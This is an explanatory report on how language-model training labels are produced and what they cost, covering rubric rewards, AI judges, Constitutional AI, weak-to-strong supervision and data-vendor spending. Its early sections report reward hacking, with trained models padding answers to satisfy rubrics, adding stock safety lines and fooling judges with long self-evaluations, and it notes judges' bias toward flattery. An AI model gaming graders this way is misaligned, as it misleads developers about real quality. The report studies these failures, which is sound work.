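Each c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is a weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an ordinary checked answer is a rubric with one criterion. Rubrics let developers use the same kind of training for medicine, law or writing.

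*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining checked answers for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions did better than using either alone. Rubrics can also penalise bad reasoning in a mathematical solution even when the final number is right.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a failure in an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues. The judge with the rubric preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's responses were more complete (up 1.07 points) but less concise (down 2.91), less accurate (down 0.85) and worse overall (down 1.02).

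The cause was the rubrics, which put more than 90% of their weight on criteria that rewarded a response for including something, such as the fact that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. A response that includes more facts meets more of these criteria, and almost nothing in the rubrics penalized padding. The model could also satisfy a safety criterion by adding a stock sentence about seeing a doctor.

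The judge can introduce errors even when the rubric is good. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the score as

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Training exploits the judge's bias, as it does with a learned reward model. That bias can favour long answers, flattery or responses that claim to be correct. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a case in which models fooled the judge by writing long evaluations of their own work.

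Developers have several partial remedies. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flaws in the rubrics before training begins. It also cites a method that drops a random selection of criteria at every step, so that the model never trains against the same rubric twice. Microsoft penalised unusually short or long responses. It also found that scoring style on a coarse scale of 0, 1 or 2 worked better than using finer scales or a separate rubric for each prompt, because the coarse scale was harder to hack. This is evidence against trying to solve the problem with ever more detailed criteria, although style may be an unusual case.

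### Do the gains carry over?

If training on mathematics made a model better at everything, the lack of a checker for essays would matter much less. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter base model on 5,000 prompts each, using the same method and amount of training, and changed only the prompts and the reward. Some copies learned from a checker and others from a reward model already trained on preferences.

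| Prompts and reward | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Maths, checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Questions from many subjects, checker | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Questions from many subjects, reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

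Training on mathematics improved programming by 24 points, although the problems included almost no code. It also made the model much better at chat, but this gain was limited. Another group trained a model on 230,000 automatically checked questions, and it scored 30.3% on the same chat test, so more questions didn't help. Training with the reward model on 5,000 chat prompts produced twice that score.

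The bottom row is surprising because a model trained on conversations, and never scored against a reference answer, did about as well at mathematics as one trained on mathematics with a checker. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have learned something about correctness from its preference data. If so, human preferences can provide some of the training signal that a checker does, but a checker can't replace them entirely.

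These were short runs with a small model, however. Training on just 1,000 prompts produced most of the gain in mathematics and code, which suggests that training mostly brought out abilities from pre-training. On AIME problems, the maths-trained model scored 14.3% and the chat-trained one 11.7%, both far below R1-Zero's score. A reward model might not remain reliable over millions of attempts at hard problems. DeepSeek avoided using one for reasoning because it expected the model being trained to exploit it.

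DeepSeek's results show the same limit on a much larger model. One stage of reinforcement learning, mostly on reasoning, raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%. On chat tests, the AlpacaEval score rose from 50.1% to 55.8%, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 77.0% to 73.2%. Chat scores improved much more in the later stage that included preference rewards.

Results also depend on the skills involved. Microsoft reports that adding science and mathematics problems helped its model with software and tool use, while the software and tool tasks neither helped nor hurt its mathematics. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Both could be true, since solving equations has more in common with fixing software than with filing an expense report.

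### The work that people still do

RLVR removes most of the work of scoring. Once Microsoft had a problem and its answer, it could score 128 attempts without human judges, then repeat this with a better model. No company could have paid people to judge R1-Zero's five million attempts at mathematics and code as carefully.

Making the tasks also takes less work than it did, but mainly where people had already made the necessary parts for other reasons. For its software tasks, Microsoft started with 102 million changes to public projects. About 4.87 million met its conditions, which included having tests and a linked description of the problem, and 265,617 of those became verified tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a public pipeline that reduced 450,000 such changes to 21,336 tasks, with a language model working out how to install each project. Like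 pre-training, this approach turns existing human work into training data through largely automatic steps.

Most jobs have no public archive of work paired with tests. Companies seldom publish thousands of expense reports, for example, with tests for whether each is right. For this kind of work, Kourabi and Patel report, AI companies hire contractors such as doctors, lawyers and finance professionals to design tasks, write solutions and specify what earns a reward. People still write most rubrics, although some companies are trying to automate this. Even in software, one researcher told Barber and Denain, many solutions can pass the tests while some are much better designed than others, so someone also has to judge the design.

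The interviewees said the hardest part of growing was maintaining quality. One founder called it the number one bottleneck and said finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. A researcher worried about contractors using a language model to do the job, and another complained that many copied websites were too buggy to be useful. Founders who sell environments have an incentive to say good ones are scarce, but researchers at companies that could use them said much the same.

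With automatically checked tasks, people still have to make each task and its grader, but they no longer have to answer each question. This saves effort because one task can support many scored attempts. The saving is largest in mathematics and code, and smallest where quality is a matter of judgement. To train a model on expense reports, for example, someone still has to decide what a correct report looks like and make sure the grader doesn't give an incorrect one the same score.

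## Can models label training data for themselves?

Pre-training data includes a good deal about expense reports, so developers can have a language model make some of these judgements. It can compare answers in place of a person, or write demonstrations for another model to imitate. Researchers have also trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, and had base models label data without outside supervision.

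### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic made the best-known early attempt in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They trained an assistant to refuse harmful requests without any human labels showing which responses were harmful. Instead, they wrote 16 principles in plain English, which they called a constitution, and had language models apply them.

The researchers began with a model that they had trained on human feedback to be helpful but not to avoid harm. When they asked it for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. A program then prompted the model to point out anything harmful in its response, and the model wrote that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When prompted to rewrite the response, the model advised against the idea. The program repeated the critique and revision four times for each request, using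 a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers then fine-tuned a base model on the revised responses, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary requests.

The revisions are demonstrations. To get preference comparisons as well, the researchers had the fine-tuned model write two responses, A and B, to each harmful request. They showed both to a second model, along with a randomly chosen principle, and asked which was better. If the second model gave A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, those probabilities became the label. Using the probabilities worked much better than recording only the winner. The rest of the process was the same as in RLHF.

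| Data | Amount | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests meant to provoke harmful responses | 42,496 | Crowdworkers |
| More requests of the same kind | 140,335 | A model, from examples |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | 182,831 | A model, using the principles |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | Crowdworkers |

People still made over 40% of the comparisons, because the researchers kept human labels for helpfulness.

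Crowdworkers found the new assistant less harmful than equally helpful ones trained entirely on human labels. It also explained its objections, whereas the older assistant often gave stock refusals. But the test favoured the new method, because Bai and colleagues had told the judges to prefer an explanation to an evasive answer. The crowdworkers who labelled the older training data had been picking the less harmful response, which rewarded evasion, so some of the difference comes from the instructions rather than from who did the labelling. Still, a developer who rewrites a principle can have a model relabel everything without paying crowdworkers to make the comparisons again.

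AI feedback didn't prevent overoptimisation. After too much training, the assistant became too harsh, or told most users who made harmful requests that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

### Do model judges agree with people?

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI labels on more equal terms than Bai and colleagues had. They had a large Google model label response pairs that people had already labelled, then trained copies of a much smaller model on each set of labels. People then judged the results.

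| Test | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (64% before training) | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons of summaries and helpful replies, people had no significant preference for either model.

The AI labeller agreed with human annotators on 78% of the summary pairs. Lee and colleagues compared this with the 73% to 77% agreement between people on the full dataset. The comparison unfairly favours the AI labeller, because they had kept only the summary pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident. Agreement was lower on the other tasks, at 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness. It also depended on the labeller's size, and the smallest one agreed with people on only 63% of summary pairs.

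The question is still open for newer models, because some agree with experts much more often than others. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compares three of them with the majority vote of three experts on 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts 75.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9% and Claude Sonnet 4 50.0%. A majority vote of the three models agreed 69.2% of the time, so adding the weakest judge to the other two produced worse labels than either of them did alone.

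For judging emotional support from chatbots, a model may be a better substitute for an expert than a crowdworker is. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) measures agreement with the average rating of two clinically trained experts, using kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two model judges scored between 0.63 and 0.72, while the average of lay raters scored between 0.41 and 0.53.

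Developers can filter labels by keeping only those on which several AI judgements agree. In a study of grammar correction, *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), labels matched the human consensus 77.4% of the time when three AI judgements were unanimous and 57.9% when they were split. Each figure comes from at most 50 pairs. The filter also removes the close comparisons, which a good model probably needs most.

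*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a model can reproduce the overall spread of experts' opinions about code without making the same decisions on individual cases. Checking that a model matches people on average is therefore not enough, because a developer wouldn't notice these disagreements.

Model judges also have biases that a model trained on their labels can learn. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), they may favour a response because of its position or length, overlook bad reasoning when the final answer is right, and be swayed by fake references and rich formatting. People are also swayed by the last two. Position bias is easy to reduce by asking about every pair twice, in both orders, and averaging the results, as Lee and colleagues did.

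Length bias is harder to correct for because judges differ in whether they prefer longer or shorter responses. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models, most of which preferred longer responses, though Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. When the longer response was more complete, all five chose it at least 88% of the time, so a blanket penalty on length would introduce new errors.

Some models used as judges favour their own outputs over other models', a bias that *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls self-preference. *Judging the Judges* finds that its strength varies by model. If a developer uses such a judge to train a new model, the new model could earn higher rewards just by sounding like the judge.

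### Demonstrations from a stronger model

Meta had already moved from human demonstrations to human comparisons with Llama 2. *Futures of the data foundry business model*, from the newsletter Interconnects, describes Llama 3.1 as a further step. By then, the best models wrote more reliable demonstrations than people did on all but the most niche topics, so developers could use models for much of that writing. Developers still needed people for preferences, evaluation and demonstrations in new and difficult areas. Thomas Scialom, who worked on Llama's post-training, said he would spend "100%" of his data budget on preferences and RLHF.

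Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's answers can teach it the stronger model's style but not its knowledge, as experiments in imitating ChatGPT showed. A chess project makes it possible to see which factual errors the trained model also copies.

In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) built a model that plays chess in a requested style, such as "solid, safe, risk-free chess". Public archives contain billions of games but no descriptions of each player's style, so he had language models write them. Each labelling model received the moves and a card of facts that a program had measured, such as when the player castled and whether there were any sacrifices. The program could then catch descriptions that contradicted the card.

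He used two teachers, Gemma-4-31B and Apertus-v1.5-70B. Gemma contradicted the card in about 4.7% of descriptions and Apertus in 18.2%. He then trained a 1-billion-parameter model to do the labelling faster.

| Descriptions used to train the small labeller | Its descriptions that contradict the card |
|---|---|
| Gemma's and Apertus's | 14% to 19% |
| Gemma's alone | About 4% to 5% |
| Gemma's, without any set containing a contradiction | 0.5% |

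The student made about as many errors as its teachers until Badanin removed the bad examples, and then it made far fewer. The 0.5% may be optimistic, because the program checked for the same five kinds of false claim when filtering the data and testing the student. The small labeller was also much faster than Gemma. It wrote five descriptions for each of the remaining 22.3 million sides (a side is one player's moves in one game). That took about 14 node-hours (an hour on one four-chip computer), while Gemma would have needed about 830.

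Adding more labels didn't make up for poor ones. With 1.75 million games from each source, Gemma's descriptions contained four to five times as much information about a game as Apertus's. The measure was how much better a model predicted the moves when given the right description instead of a wrong one. Apertus described nearly every game as an attack on the king with pawn pushes, trades and sacrifices. When Badanin added only the Apertus labels that had passed the check to Gemma's, the student learned less well than from Gemma's alone, probably because the check missed other invented events.

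The student's descriptions were also less varied. In samples of a million, 58% of its short labels were distinct, compared with 86% of Gemma's. The lower variety did no measurable harm here, but a general assistant needs a wider range of responses. Chess is also a favourable case for filtering, because a program can compare each label with the board, while most conversations have no such record to check against.

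### When there is no stronger model

A laboratory with the world's best model has no stronger model to copy, but it can have the model judge its own work. Lee and colleagues had a small model rate its own replies from 1 to 10 and used the ratings as rewards in training. People judging helpfulness preferred the trained version's replies to the original's 66% of the time. The model had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the result still depended on human labels, but the method didn't use a stronger model.

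Programs that check answers are another source of labels. Microsoft, for example, collected its model's successful solutions and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. This doesn't work for questions that no program can check, and people may eventually be worse than the model at judging those answers. A lab would then have to train a strong model on labels from weaker judges.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by letting a small model play the part of the human labeller. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they fine-tuned a large base model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling on its performance. Their measure is

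performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the small teacher is right 60% of the time and the large model could reach 90% with correct labels, the gap is 30 points. A student that scores 75% has recovered half of that gap, and one that scores 84% has recovered 80% of it. A student that copied all the teacher's answers, including its errors, would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

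The student can beat its teacher because it already has most of the relevant ability from pre-training. If the task is to tell whether a film review is positive, the labels mainly show the student which question to answer, and random mistakes don't form a pattern that it can easily learn. But a weak teacher's mistakes do follow patterns. If it misreads every sarcastic review, the student can learn to do the same.

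When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers added a term to the loss. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that this term reinforces the student model's confidence in its own predictions. GPT-4 could then disagree with its supervisor when it was sure of its answer.

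The results were poor for reward modelling, where the student had to predict which ChatGPT responses people would prefer. This task is the closest to the labelling that developers want to replace. No method worked in every setting.

Burns and colleagues also point out that their test may be too easy. The large model was trained on plenty of text by people who could do these tasks well, whereas nobody has written text that shows superhuman performance. A future model might also learn to imitate human errors more readily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's, because it would be trained on so much text about people. Although the researchers held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks, they often checked their methods against the correct answers during development, which a laboratory couldn't do if its model had surpassed the people judging it.

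Later work found the method least effective where developers would need it most. In image recognition, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that students recovered a lot when the teacher was already close to the ceiling, and steadily less as the gap widened. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on the student's error that depend on the teacher's accuracy and calibration (whether labels it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time). Too much training on weak labels makes the student fit the teacher's errors. For predicting numerical outputs, however, the paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

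### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dispensed with the teacher. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for a set of labels that a base model finds easy to predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. The score for a set of labels is

U = α × Σ log P(label | its example, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

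Here α sets how much predictability counts. Suppose a model has to label four sums as true or false, and α is 1. With invented probabilities, the scores might be:

| Labels for 2+2=4, 2+2=5, 3+5=8, 3+5=9 | Probability of each label given the rest | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false | 0.90 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, false, false, true | 0.50 | 0 | −2.77 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | 2 | −2.21 |

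The second set follows no rule, so the model can't infer one label from the others. In the last set every label is easy to guess, but the labels contradict each other, since 2+2 can't be both 4 and 5. Without the penalty for contradictions, this useless set would score highest.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long for a large task, so the program starts by giving random labels to a few examples (typically eight). It then adds or revises one label at a time, choosing the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the rest. It resolves any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also accepts some changes that lower the score, so that it can recover from a bad start.

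Llama 3 base models fine-tuned on these labels did as well as models fine-tuned on correct labels at recognising true claims and correct solutions to school maths problems. They also beat models trained on crowdworkers' labels at choosing the more helpful and harmless response. However, the crowdworkers' training data had only one label for each pair of responses, while the test answers came from a majority of four human labels, so this comparison doesn't show that the method beats careful human labelling.

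In another test, the model had to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators were right only 60% of the time. The model was right 80% of the time whether it learned from its own labels or from correct ones, but it did worse when it learned from the annotators' labels. Learning from the annotators is an example of weak supervision with real people as the teachers.

Wen and colleagues then had a Claude 4 Sonnet base model label 5,000 pairs of responses, and used the labels to train a reward model and an assistant. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. The scores came from another Claude model's reward model, which presumably depended partly on human labels, so people were still indirectly involved in the test.

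The method can't find a preference that the base model has no way to infer. The researchers made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and they counted that poem as the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and its labels were no more accurate than random guesses. The method could fail in the same way on a company's refund rule or its choice between two reasonable tones of voice, because many other rules would produce equally consistent labels.

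*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of this limit. Looking for consistent labels works when the pre-trained model already closely approximates the pattern the developer wants. The paper calls the full process semi-supervised because the model learned from people's writing before it labelled anything.

A few human labels may be enough for a model to identify the right preference. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses a small classifier on a model's internal activity to label more comparisons. In a small human evaluation, the resulting model beat one trained on 50,000 original labels in 76.2% of comparisons. With a different training method, though, the model trained on the original labels did better.

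### A thousand dollars' worth of labels

Synthetic labels don't have to be as good as human ones if a developer can afford a hundred times as many. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared the two on equal budgets. They put the cost of a human comparison at $1.30, while their synthetic comparisons cost about one cent each for helpfulness and two cents each for summaries. For helpfulness, a thousand dollars therefore bought 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

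An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic conversations, with two possible final responses for each. Another model judged every pair 32 times, in random order, and the majority verdict became the label. Judging accounted for nearly 99% of the cost of the helpfulness set. The researchers fine-tuned three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the preferred responses, then on the comparisons. A third model judged the fine-tuned models' responses against reference answers.

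Synthetic data gave most of its benefit in the first $100 of spending for summaries and the first few hundred dollars for helpfulness. Adding more had little effect or did harm. For example, Olmo 3's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000. Human data did almost nothing for helpfulness at that budget, but results from the best human source kept improving as spending rose. At $13,000, they beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models.

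On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. The Llama model's win rate reached 72% with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 of human data. Qwen's win rate even fell from 41% to 20% with 230 human examples, and it took about 6,000 to recover. Dividing the $13,000 between human and synthetic data didn't help either, and Lee and colleagues had also seen no gain from combining human and AI labels.

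Human sources differed from each other almost as much as they differed from synthetic ones. Models fine-tuned on HelpSteer3, whose annotators follow explicit guidelines, improved steadily with more data. Fine-tuning on a collection that infers preferences from Reddit votes made all three models worse. The researchers suspect that votes reward humour and visibility as well as helpfulness.

This comparison is probably too favourable to synthetic data. The human comparisons of summaries date from 2020, while a much newer model wrote the synthetic summaries, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of who chose between summaries. A model also judged the results. It agreed with two of the researchers on 66% to 78% of a small sample, about as often as they agreed with each other, but it could still favour text that sounds like a model wrote it. The cost given for a synthetic label also excludes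 the cost of any human labels used to make the generator and the judge.

The $1.30 is an estimate from an earlier Anthropic project, but prices from $1.00 to $1.60 gave the same pattern. Model size is the more important uncertainty, because a better generator might keep improving the models for longer, and larger base models might respond differently to both kinds of data.

### Teaching behaviour during pre-training

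Instead of waiting for fine-tuning, developers can put examples of the behaviour they want into the pre-training text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic text to teach values, whereas SynPro's rewritten web pages are meant to teach knowledge.

The researchers started with 500 billion tokens of ordinary pre-training text, used a classifier to find the harmful documents, and added an equal amount of harmless text. For each of these documents, a language model wrote a short first-person comment, based on a constitution. The researchers inserted the comment at a random point in the document, after a marker for the assistant's voice, and it responded only to the text before that point. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up only about 0.5% of the training text.

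The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models with comments throughout pre-training, only near the end, at both times, or not at all. They then fine-tuned every model identically on 300,000 synthetic conversations in the same voice.

Comments throughout pre-training gave the best results on questions about the constitution and led to safer choices in moral dilemmas, such as whether an AI that discovers fabricated results in a drug trial should report them even though the drug saves lives. Comments near the end didn't improve those choices, but they were enough to make the model harder to trick into answering harmful requests. On the dilemmas, early comments gave an advantage of about 4 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens and 19 points for the larger one. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and even the larger model is small. The dilemma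 tests measured the probability that the model gave each choice, which may differ from what it would do in a real situation.

Early comments didn't replace fine-tuning. When the fine-tuning conversations kept their original answers instead of using the synthetic voice, much of the benefit disappeared. Developers using this method therefore need synthetic labels at both stages, and an error in the constitution would affect both.

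### What people still choose

People wrote the constitutions for both projects. Bai and colleagues chose their principles in what they call an ad hoc way, and say a larger group should rewrite them for real use. Using more of the principles didn't make the revised responses less harmful, so the wording probably matters more than the number. Wen and colleagues needed only a sentence asking for the more helpful, harmless and honest response, plus a rule against contradictions, but people still had to choose those qualities.

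Models may also need examples of the task. Bai and colleagues' model sometimes wrote a critique instead of a revision, so they showed it worked examples of both. But more examples aren't always better. On summaries, the choices of Lee and colleagues' labelling model matched people's 77.4% of the time with detailed instructions alone, and 69.8% with eight examples added.

Checking is the hardest of these jobs to hand over. In the chess project, automatic scores were enough to identify the clearly broken teachers but not the best of the rest, so Badanin read the remaining teachers' descriptions side by side. Apertus's descriptions looked as good to him as Gemma's, but comparing them with the board showed that Apertus's contained about four times as many false claims.

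## What do labels cost, and does the spending show that they are the bottleneck?

People have to spend time comparing chess descriptions with a board, designing tasks and writing rubrics. AI companies buy much of this work through data vendors, which recruit and manage the workers and sell the results. Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI are among the best known.

### Prices

*AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that vendors recruit specialists for $100 an hour or more. Pay depends heavily on the profession. The first three rates below come from Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* (January 2026), and the last from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

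| Profession | Highest advertised pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Video editor | $45 |
| Poet | $150 |
| Dermatologist | $250 |
| Civil rights attorney | $400 |

These are maximum rates, so typical pay is probably lower. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

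Tasks for reinforcement learning mostly cost between $200 and $2,000 each, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees. At $100 an hour, that pays for 2 to 20 hours of an expert's time, ignoring the vendor's share. A few very complex software tasks cost $20,000.

A task costs more if the model needs a simulated application to practise in. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a close copy of a complex product such as Slack at about $300,000. If each copy is used for 300 tasks, the simple one adds about $67 to the cost of each task and the complex one adds $1,000.

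Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that a customer pays four to five times as much for exclusive use. The premium makes sense because a vendor can resell the same product at almost no cost, as ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* points out. Inc. Russia, relaying a TechCrunch report from August 2026, puts the vendor Micro1's gross margin on such ready-made data at 80% to 90%. Products also lose value as models improve, so vendors have a reason to sell to as many customers as they can while the tasks are still hard enough to be useful.

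### Who does the work

In Gold's *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Mercor's chief executive says the company hires mostly software engineers, followed by people in finance, medicine and law. Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, questions models about cases like those she has treated and corrects answers that seem misleading or unsafe. Others take the work because they can't find anything else. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows a former journalist, given the pseudonym Katya, who lost her marketing work to ChatGPT. She had to install monitoring software, and managers called the customer only "the client". She and several hundred others wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria, and each task took hours. She liked the job and the pay, but the project stopped without warning after her second day, and a supervisor cancelled it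 a few days later.

The monitoring is partly meant to stop contractors from using AI to do the work, which a Mercor spokeswoman told Mint some had done. It also creates a privacy risk. After a data breach in 2026, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits alleging that it had exposed interview recordings, facial data and screenshots of people's computers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor disputes the claims. Meta paused its work with the company while it investigated.

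The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each, or about three hours of work at $45 an hour, so many of them presumably work part-time.

### Did labels cost more than compute in 2024?

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compare this spending with the cost of computing. They added up estimates of the 2024 revenue of major data vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, and the reported computing costs of training six leading models from that year: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. The vendors' revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost. Zhu and Kang conclude that human data will be the bottleneck for AI progress if current trends continue.

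The two totals cover very different things. The vendors' revenue includes work for other customers and for models that were never released. The computing total covers only the final training runs of six models, not the earlier experiments. Zhu and Kang state this in their footnotes, but it greatly affects the result.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much compute spending is left out when only final runs are counted. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only 9.6% of that went on final runs. The other two companies in the study are much smaller Chinese developers that had just published their accounts before going public. The last column below recalculates the 3.1 by applying each company's share to all six developers.

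| Company | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Labels relative to all this computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 0.30 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 0.38 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 0.70 |

Labels cost less than compute in every row. The ratios are rough, because the shares are very uncertain estimates and the vendors' revenue doesn't include labels that AI companies make in-house. Scale AI's entire 2024 revenue, about $870 million, was also only around a sixth of what OpenAI alone spent on research computing.

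Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute much of the increase in labelling costs to Mercor, whose annualised revenue reportedly rose from $1 million to $100 million, and they don't expect such growth to continue. But that $99 million increase is small compared with Scale AI's revenue, so it could hardly have multiplied the industry's total by 88.

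The 88 may be an average of the companies' growth rates. Suppose one company's revenue grows from $1 million to $100 million and another's from $400 million to $800 million. Their combined revenue grows 2.2-fold, but the average of their growth factors is 51. An average like that is high mostly because the fastest-growing company started so small.

### The price of a MiniMax label

Zhu and Kang's other evidence comes from two individual models. MiniMax-M1 used about 140,000 samples for reinforcement learning and about $500,000 of compute. At an assumed $100 per sample, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used 600 samples and $360 of compute. At the same price, its data would have cost $60,000, or 167 times as much.

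Zhu and Kang point out that the data would still cost more than the compute if their price of $100 per sample were ten times too high. They are right, because MiniMax's samples would have to cost less than $3.57 each for the compute to cost more. But they assumed that a person would charge $100 to make each sample, which is not a price that MiniMax paid. Developers can often get tasks more cheaply from existing material, as Microsoft did for most of its 5 million science and mathematics problems. At $100 each, all 5 million would have cost $500 million.

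The $500,000 is also a small part of what MiniMax spent on computing. The hypothetical $14 million is about a tenth of the $141 million the company spent on computing for research and development in one year. These cases show that new labels can cost far more than one short training run, but they don't show that a company spends more on labels than on computing.

### Spending in 2026

The figures for 2026 are larger but not much more reliable. willdepue estimates that spending across all data vendors is roughly $7 billion a year, but gives no source. The vendors' own figures make this plausible. According to Inc. Russia, by summer Mercor had reached $2 billion in gross annualised revenue and Micro1 $500 million, while Handshake had passed $1 billion earlier in the year. Those three add up to $3.5 billion, without counting Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing or any smaller company.

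Annualised revenue can make a fast-growing company look larger than it is. In NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*, from November 2026, Mercor's chief executive gives $3 billion a year and $250 million for the latest month. The first number is simply the second times twelve, so Mercor hasn't yet sold $3 billion of data in a year. These are also gross figures, which include the contractors' pay. Micro1's net revenue was only $150 million to $200 million, so it kept 30% to 40% of what customers paid. (Inc. Russia also says that Micro1 keeps 60% to 70%, which doesn't match its own dollar figures.)

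In Gold's article, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook values the sector at $17 billion or more. It's unclear what this measures. If it means annual sales, it is more than twice willdepue's figure. If it means what the companies are worth, it is too low, because investors valued Scale AI alone at about $29 billion.

Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American labelling companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) attributes the figure to two entrepreneurs, who said they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers all kinds of labelling.

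Anthropic's figures allow a comparison within one company, although the data spending is only a reported plan. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Its computing costs come from its IPO prospectus. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026.

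News outlets disagree about the computing and infrastructure expenses in Anthropic's updated prospectus for the first nine months of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* and Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* report that these expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* gives $14.4 billion as the total.

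| Spending | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| All data vendors, one year | About $7 billion | willdepue, no source given |
| Anthropic, RL environments, one year | Over $1 billion | News report of a discussion |
| Anthropic, computing, 2025 | $7.3 billion | Prospectus, as quoted in the press |
| Anthropic, computing, first nine months of 2026 | About $18.8 billion, or $14.4 billion | Prospectus, as read by different outlets |
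| OpenAI, research computing, 2026 | About $19 billion | Projection in Barber and Denain |

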